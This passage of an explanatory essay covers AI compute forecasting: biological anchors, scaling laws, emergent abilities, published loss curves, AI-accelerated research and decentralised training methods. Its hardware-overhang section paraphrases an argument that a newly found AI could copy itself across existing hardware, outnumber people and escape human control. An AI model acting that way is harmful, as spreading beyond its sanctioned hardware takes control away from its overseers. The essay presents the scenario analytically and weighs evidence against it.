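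Small differences in yearly growth have large effects in Cotra's model because effective compute has to grow so much. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by a factor of 10¹², but at 10.7-fold it takes under 12 years. Alexander reports that a later version of the model, rerun with the measured growth rates, put human-level AI in about 2030.

Cotra had said she spent the least time on this part of the forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a fixed test. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while leading AI systems still had many.

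The record is a much better test of Cotra's growth rates than of her anchors. If methods improved threefold a year for six years, GPT-6 Astra's training run was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods. That is about 70 times the lifetime anchor, but less than a hundredth of the lowest neural-network figure. By December 2026 AI had not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, while the other anchors remain untested.

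The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he doubted that the brain's use of computation reveals how much a machine needs, and he expected new methods to invalidate the calculation. David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*, criticized Cotra's estimate that machines were about 300 times less efficient than brains, give or take a factor of ten. He pointed out that she based it largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they cannot measure how good AI methods were in 2020.

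In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set rough limits. That is a fairer use, but the limits also depend on growth rates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

### The hardware overhang argument

If hardware can run ahead of software for years, a late breakthrough in software could have a sudden effect. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this a "computing overhang", and other writers call it a hardware overhang. Their argument has four steps:

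1. Computing power keeps doubling and becomes very cheap.
2. The algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find, so machines do not become generally intelligent as the hardware grows.
3. Somebody finds the algorithms at a time when the world already has far more computing power than one such mind needs.
4. The new AI is software, so copies of it can spread across the existing hardware. They soon outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

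According to this argument, slow progress in software makes the change more abrupt, because more hardware will be available when the breakthrough comes. Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought people might then lose control quickly, especially if the AI could also improve its own design.

Running more minds and running them faster both use the same supply of computing power. At the central estimate, the computing power available in March 2026 could run 20 million minds at human speed, or 20,000 minds a thousand times faster. Outnumbering 8 billion people with minds running at human speed would take 400 times as much hardware. At the low estimate it would take only four times as much, which growth of 2.5-fold a year would supply in about eighteen months.

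The main objection to the second step is that researchers need compute to train systems and see which methods work, so software tends to improve along with hardware. Moravec made this case in 1998. AI researchers had been stuck for decades on computers that performed about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. When machines became a hundred times faster in the 1990s, programs that learned from examples began to replace hand-written rules for reading print and recognising speech.

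A method can also look unpromising until there is enough compute to run it properly. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, then the usual way to train neural networks, suited networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled poorly beyond that. Developers now use it to train models with many billions of parameters. Epoch AI notes that many methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had the compute to make them competitive. In those cases the software existed before the hardware it needed, which is the reverse of an overhang.

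The record from 2020 to 2026 mostly supports this reply. AI's abilities rose year after year as developers spent more on training, and companies bought most of the chips because AI was already useful. With a large overhang, AI would have improved little while chips piled up, then jumped when someone found the missing method. Alexander found only one clear break in the trend, around 2024. Developers learned to get better results by letting models work longer on each problem, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster. This was a small overhang, since the new method got more out of chips that companies already owned.

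A training run larger than GPT-6 Astra's is still possible. The world's AI chips, running at a third of their rated speed, could match its number of operations in about 39 hours. Their owners could reassign many of them if a much better method appeared.

Because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, the number of human-level systems could also jump suddenly, even if software has not lagged long behind hardware. A developer that trains a human-level model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs chips that sustain about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the finished model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to work at human speed, and memory is sufficient, the same chips can run more than 100,000 copies of it the day after training ends.

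## How computing power turns into capability

More compute makes a language model better at predicting text, and the improvement is regular enough that a short formula can predict how large its errors will be, though not what the model will be able to do. Developers also spend compute on training by trial and error and on longer reasoning, where the returns follow different patterns.

### The scaling law

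Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Some researchers call this log-perplexity.

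A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. The best-known version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. Researchers find A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the second and third terms shrink as N and D grow.

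Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell smoothly as OpenAI increased model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

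*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that, contrary to earlier advice, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models to reach this conclusion, then tested it with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had used about the same compute on much less text.

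Hoffmann and colleagues also published the formula above, but their constants contained an error. For Chinchilla's own compute budget, they give an optimum of about 60 tokens per parameter, three times as many as DeepMind used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which give an optimum close to the 20 tokens per parameter that had worked.

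With these constants, the loss falls only a little when compute rises tenfold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a budget of C operations requires 6 × N × D = C. The table gives the values of N and D that minimise the loss for two budgets.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 310 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Training tokens (D) | 5.3 trillion | 16 trillion |
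| Error from limited size | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Error from limited text | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 1.912 | 1.880 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 1.7 per cent and raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 14.8 to 15.3 per cent. The avoidable part of the loss falls by about a third, and halving it would take about 49 times the compute. The exact figures are illustrative, since the constants come from much smaller models and one collection of text, but every version of the scaling law has diminishing returns.

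### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A particular skill can change a lot while a model's average loss falls only slightly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those tokens a 1 per cent probability to being almost certain of them. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, yet it has gone from useless at sums to reliable.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10²³ FLOP.

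Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 70 per cent per token it scores 3 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had reported on a large set of tests appeared under two scoring rules.

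All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because a lot of real work is also all or nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful in practice because a developer who tracks partial credit may be able to anticipate an ability before it appears.

Later research has made both positions look too simple. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes did about equally well on tests when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tests the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In another 2024 paper, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because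 they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers, which the scaling law does not predict.

The scaling law therefore reliably predicts a model's average prediction error, but it is a poor guide to when a given ability will arrive. It also has no term for superintelligence. A very good predictor of human writing could know more than any single writer, since it has to predict all of them, but nobody has found a loss at which a model would exceed people in virtually all domains.

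### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This can teach the model methods that no person wrote down. It also provides less feedback per computing operation than pretraining, because pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a long attempt at a proof may receive only one grade.

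Researchers know less about the returns to compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured them using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then reaching a plateau. Some changes in method raised the plateau, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. At least on the problems tested, adding compute to a poor method would therefore eventually stop helping.

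A trained model can also use more compute on each question, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or making several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance. If *p* is zero, extra attempts do not help.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how repeated attempts affected a model's ability to fix a set of real software faults. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250. Automatic tests identified the successful attempts. Without such tests, somebody would have had to search through as many as 250 attempts per fault to find one that worked.

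Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. When the nonprofit ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, using 172 times as much compute raised its score on a set of visual puzzles from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent. On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points until the score nears the maximum.

These two uses of compute made progress faster in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with longer reasoning, with earlier models on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. On the fourth, models had only five attempts to write working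 code and no outside tools, and their progress showed no acceleration. Superintelligence would also require gains in fields where checking is slow or subjective, and there is much less evidence of acceleration in those fields.

### What the published loss curves show

AI developers usually keep their models' losses secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He also proposed that developers use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. OpenAI measured all the models on the same private sample of its own computer code. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses are much lower than those in the table above.

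Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published their analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka took the loss curve as evidence that pretraining still had room to improve.

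Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend, because under the scaling law, compute that grows by the same factor each year lowers the loss by a little less each year. OpenAI may have used much more compute for its newest models, found better methods, or trained them on text more like its own code. We cannot tell from the curve alone which of these caused the bend.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expected "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He had an unusually good record of past losses to work from, but said he did not know what those capabilities would be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

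Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the exchange of data but argued that loss does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan's main evidence came from OpenAI's models. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one number.

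| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict code about equally well before reinforcement learning, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. This is consistent with the findings of Du and colleagues, who compared models before reinforcement learning. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

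The heights of the two companies' curves are not comparable, because each company uses its own data and way of splitting text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into twice as many tokens, that model's loss per token will be half as large. The shapes are easier to compare. Anthropic's curve also ends with a large drop, for an unreleased model from November 2026 that scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

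### Better methods and better data

The scaling law describes one method at a time. Its constants change with algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. To work out how much of AI's improvement comes from hardware, researchers have to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. It places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It assumes that a model's ability equals *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is its training compute and *b* is the quality of its methods. Models in one family share the same methods, so comparing large and small members gives *k*, which averaged 0.168 across three families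 of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching a given ability therefore took about a sixth as much compute as the year before, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

Leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year in total, about 54 per cent of it from better methods. That leaves 0.25 units for compute, which by the same formula would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. This is close to the measured growth in training compute, so the split is at least consistent with it.

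The uncertainty is very large. Estimates from the three Llama families alone range from no improvement in efficiency to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that later developers cut the compute needed to match an existing level of capability by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This is a different quantity, because matching a level is easier than reaching it first.

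The proportion of compute saved by better methods probably varies with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments explained less than a factor of ten, and other published work added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, with Transformers, which process many tokens at once. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute.

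Part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is a benefit of larger computers, as Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose a developer switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of its models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold as the models get larger, the usual calculation credits the developer with a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, although its algorithms did not change after 2018.

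Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6.

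The gap is what one would expect if many improvements help only in large models, though Patel and Han also left out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of leading companies. They suggest that research on model design mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that do not occur in small ones. Improvements of that kind and additional hardware are each of little use without the other.

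### Training runs that would have fitted on older hardware

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, which allows a more direct test of the claim that hardware growth causes progress. That figure includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

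A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 20,000 H100 chips about 87 days at a third of their rated speed. Those chips would make up about a thousandth of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. The 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 could have completed the run in about 17 days in September 2024. The hardware needed to train most of the 2026 Claude models therefore existed at least two years earlier, but developers did not yet know how to use it that well.

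They acquired that knowledge partly by using more hardware. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money pays for serving customers, but some pays for experiments that compare methods. The final training run can stay modest in size while the research behind it uses more and more compute.

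*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI ability depends on computing power. It measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

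Steady growth in experiments then produces steady growth in efficiency, so time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon. If this relationship holds and OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028, as the company projected in 2025, agents that complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

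One part of the model, the link between compute and time horizon under fixed methods, was checked on two families of AI models. The relationship was close to expectations over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top of that range. The more important assumption is that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits the search for better methods. That assumption may fail if AI systems can do research.

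### AI that helps with AI research

AI can make capability depend less on new hardware by finding better methods for the chips that developers already have. If the resulting AI can then find still better methods, the cycle could become Good's intelligence explosion through software alone.

Whitfill and colleagues give a version of their equation that includes researchers. In simplified form, the rate at which the efficiency of methods, *A*, improves is proportional to:

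A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × R^α)^λ

Here *E* is compute for experiments and *R* is research labour. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the efficiency of methods also doubles the research labour those chips can supply. Then *R* grows in proportion to *A*, while *E* stays the same. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(αλ−β). Progress speeds up if αλ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

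Rough figures put the real world near the boundary between fading and accelerating progress. This calculation gives labour a weight of 0.55 and assumes that compute for experiments has grown fivefold a year, like training compute, and that the research workforce has doubled each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If methods have improved threefold a year, αλ/β is about 0.55, so progress on fixed hardware would fade. If they have improved sixfold a year, the ratio is about 0.9, and above 7.5-fold it exceeds 1 and progress would accelerate. Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so existing measurements are too uncertain to show which would happen.

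Evidence that AI already speeds up research comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

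Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

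Breaks in this kind of index can also be misleading. Ho and colleagues tested their own method of detecting accelerations on simulated data and found that, on average, it detected one in 38 per cent of cases where there was none. METR's method is different, but it also looks for a change of slope in a small number of noisy scores.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation for the break at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but it leaves less for AI assistance to explain than METR's 80 per cent.

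If AI helps a research team think of ideas and write code faster, the team will want to run more experiments, which can use more compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written digest, summarises an argument that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not growth in compute for research. On the argument's assumptions that labour contributes 55 per cent of research progress and compute 45 per cent, and that a sensible company would increase both together, AI would account for about 44 of METR's 80 percentage points and the extra compute for about 36.

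The split depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will buy fewer, and AI assistance will deserve more of the credit. But the digest quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which supports the view that experiments still limit progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, so experiments could be essential to progress without limiting it in that period.

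Faster coding alone can speed up research by only a limited amount. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects. Larger gains require AI to help choose experiments, interpret results and get more information from each experiment. The last of these matters most for the link with hardware, because it lets researchers answer more questions with the same number of chips.

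### Whether hardware growth is necessary or sufficient

Hardware growth is not sufficient for superintelligence. On Ho and colleagues' figures, a developer that kept its methods fixed and increased its training compute 4.5-fold each year would progress at a little under half the recent rate. Progress could be even slower, because training text could run short and reinforcement learning can plateau. Nobody has shown that current methods would lead to superintelligence at any amount of compute.

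Hardware growth was almost certainly necessary for the progress up to 2026. The Transformer's largest advantages appear only at large scale, and developers needed many experiments to find out which methods worked.

Further hardware growth may not be necessary. If the world's stock of AI chips had stopped growing in December 2026, developers could still have done far larger training runs than any so far and kept improving their methods. Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions, progress would then keep slowing. If AI can do most of the research and methods improve quickly enough, progress could continue or even accelerate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research done by AI to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, though he still calls compute an important foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

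More computing power makes superintelligence more likely by allowing larger models, longer reasoning and more experiments. The old argument uses growth in computing power alone to predict when superintelligence will arrive. Such a forecast could be many years too early if the right methods are hard to find, or too late if AI finds them on existing chips.

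## Training one model on computers spread across a network

Separate computers can train one AI model together over the internet, but they spend most of their time waiting for data unless developers greatly reduce how much the machines send each other. Researchers have cut this traffic by factors of hundreds or thousands. Even so, the largest decentralised training run known by December 2026 used about one two-thousandth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

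Decentralised training means training one model on machines with many owners, connected over the ordinary internet. Multi-data-centre training means training one model across several large sites owned by one organisation. The two use similar algorithms, so people often cite progress in one as evidence about the other. But a company with several data centres already owns the chips and can pay for fast links between them, while a decentralised project has to persuade strangers to supply chips, cope when they leave without warning and check that they don't cheat.

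### Why separate computers do not simply add up

Ordinarily, when many chips train a model, each group of chips holds a copy of it. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a change in each parameter would affect the error. The groups then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before any of them starts the next batch. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself.

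Computers inside a data centre exchange data quickly because their links carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. Volunteers' connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, with delays of tens or hundreds of milliseconds, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the communication time for training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumes machines that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical home speed. Sending a gradient of 32-bit numbers and receiving the average back means transferring 671 billion × 32 × 2 bits, which takes about eight days. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. Adding more computers would not help, because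 each one would still have to send a full gradient over its own link.

The wait shrinks if the machines exchange updates less often and send less precise numbers.

| Method | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total time sending data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every batch, 32-bit numbers | 235,000 | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| Every 500 batches, 32-bit numbers | 470 | 8 days | 10 years |
| Every 500 batches, 4-bit numbers | 470 | 1 day | 1.3 years |

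The last row is 4,000 times better than the first, and machines can spend less of the remaining delay waiting if they compute while they send. But at two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1.3 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home graphics card.

### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each participant train alone for many steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. A participant, or worker, can be one computer or a whole data centre. Each round has five steps:

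1. Every worker starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Worker *i* takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text. These are the inner steps, and they leave it with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each worker calculates Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, the total change it has made. Researchers call this a pseudo-gradient, because it does the job of a gradient but covers *H* steps instead of one.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
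5. An outer step updates the shared parameters, and every worker copies the result and starts again.

The outer step uses two formulas:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here *m* is the momentum, which carries forward updates from earlier rounds and gives older ones less weight. The number β sets how slowly that weight declines, and α sets the step size.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Without momentum and with α equal to 1, the new shared value is 0.92, the average of the workers' two values. Momentum moves it further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) later tested a 512-million-parameter model in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* and found that removing the outer momentum raised DiLoCo's loss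 from 2.76 to 2.87.

The original experiment used eight workers and a model with 150 million parameters. The workers exchanged updates every 500 steps, so they communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. The finished model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

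DiLoCo alone does not make it possible to train very large models over home connections. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated a 671-billion-parameter model that took 20 seconds per training step. Ordinary training needed 569 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing 80 per cent of the time. Exchanging updates every 300 steps cut this to 6.2 gigabits per second. A data centre can easily buy that much bandwidth, but it is about 100 times the home speed in Epoch AI's example.

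### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo reduces the size of each message as well as the number of messages. Each worker sends only the largest changes and keeps a record of everything it left out. In each round, worker *r* makes these calculations:

eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ))

eᵣ ← eᵣ − sᵣ

θ ← θ − α × (average of all the sᵣ)

The first line adds the new pseudo-gradient, Δᵣ, to eᵣ, the worker's backlog of unsent changes. In the second line, Top-k picks the *k* largest entries in each block of the backlog, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The worker sends the result, sᵣ, and subtracts it from the backlog. The last line applies the average of all the workers' messages to the shared model.

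The backlog stops small but steady changes from getting lost. If a parameter changes by 0.01 every round, its entry in the backlog grows until it is large enough to send. With β at 0.95, the backlog also loses 5 per cent of its value each round, so this entry can never exceed 0.2 (0.01 ÷ 0.05). Sarfi and colleagues found that the backlog has much the same effect as DiLoCo's outer momentum, so SparseLoCo leaves outer momentum out.

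In Covenant-72B, a large run that used this method, the software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 values from each. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block as 32-bit numbers would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

Sarfi and colleagues compared SparseLoCo with other methods on a model with 512 million parameters, using eight workers. The total below is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

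| Method | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total sent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of values | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

Sending about 3 per cent of the values cut traffic almost 900-fold with hardly any loss of quality. Sending under 1 per cent noticeably reduced quality. The largest model in these experiments had 2 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times as large.

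### Splitting a model's layers between machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. In Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are data-centre equipment. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, instead divides the model's layers into stages and puts each stage on a different machine. The first machine processes a piece of text and sends its results to the second, and so on to the last. Corrections then travel back through the machines in reverse order.

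This removes the memory problem but requires constant communication, because data crosses every boundary for every piece of text. Pluralis-8B, the company's 2026 model, used pieces of 4,096 tokens and represented each token with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, each piece comes to 671 megabits, which takes over three seconds to send at 200 Mbps.

Pluralis cut the data sent between machines about 100-fold by changing the model. Every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, and Pluralis restricted those additions to about 51 fixed directions out of a possible 5,120. Each output matrix *W* has the form ZUᵀ, where *U* contains the shared directions and training adjusts only *Z*. A machine can then send 51 coordinates per token, and the next machine can rebuild the full list exactly. The restriction gives the model less freedom, leaving it with about 8.6 billion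 trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion.

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies have to stay similar. Every 20 steps the machines average 5 per cent of their parameters in the background, so a full pass through the parameters takes 400 steps. If a machine misses a round, it keeps its old values for that 5 per cent until the next pass.

Larger models suit this method better. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. The benefit shrinks if the larger model needs more stages, since each extra boundary adds a delay.

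### What more participants cost in quality

Adding workers brings diminishing returns even if communication takes no time. Douillard and colleagues gave every worker the same number of steps, so 64 workers used eight times as much compute and data as eight workers did, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. Each extra worker helps estimate the direction in which the parameters should move, but once the estimate is good, more workers add little. Training still requires many steps, one after another.

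Charles and colleagues measured how loss changes when more workers share a fixed amount of data. With eight workers exchanging updates every 30 steps, loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two workers, models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters did slightly better than with ordinary training.

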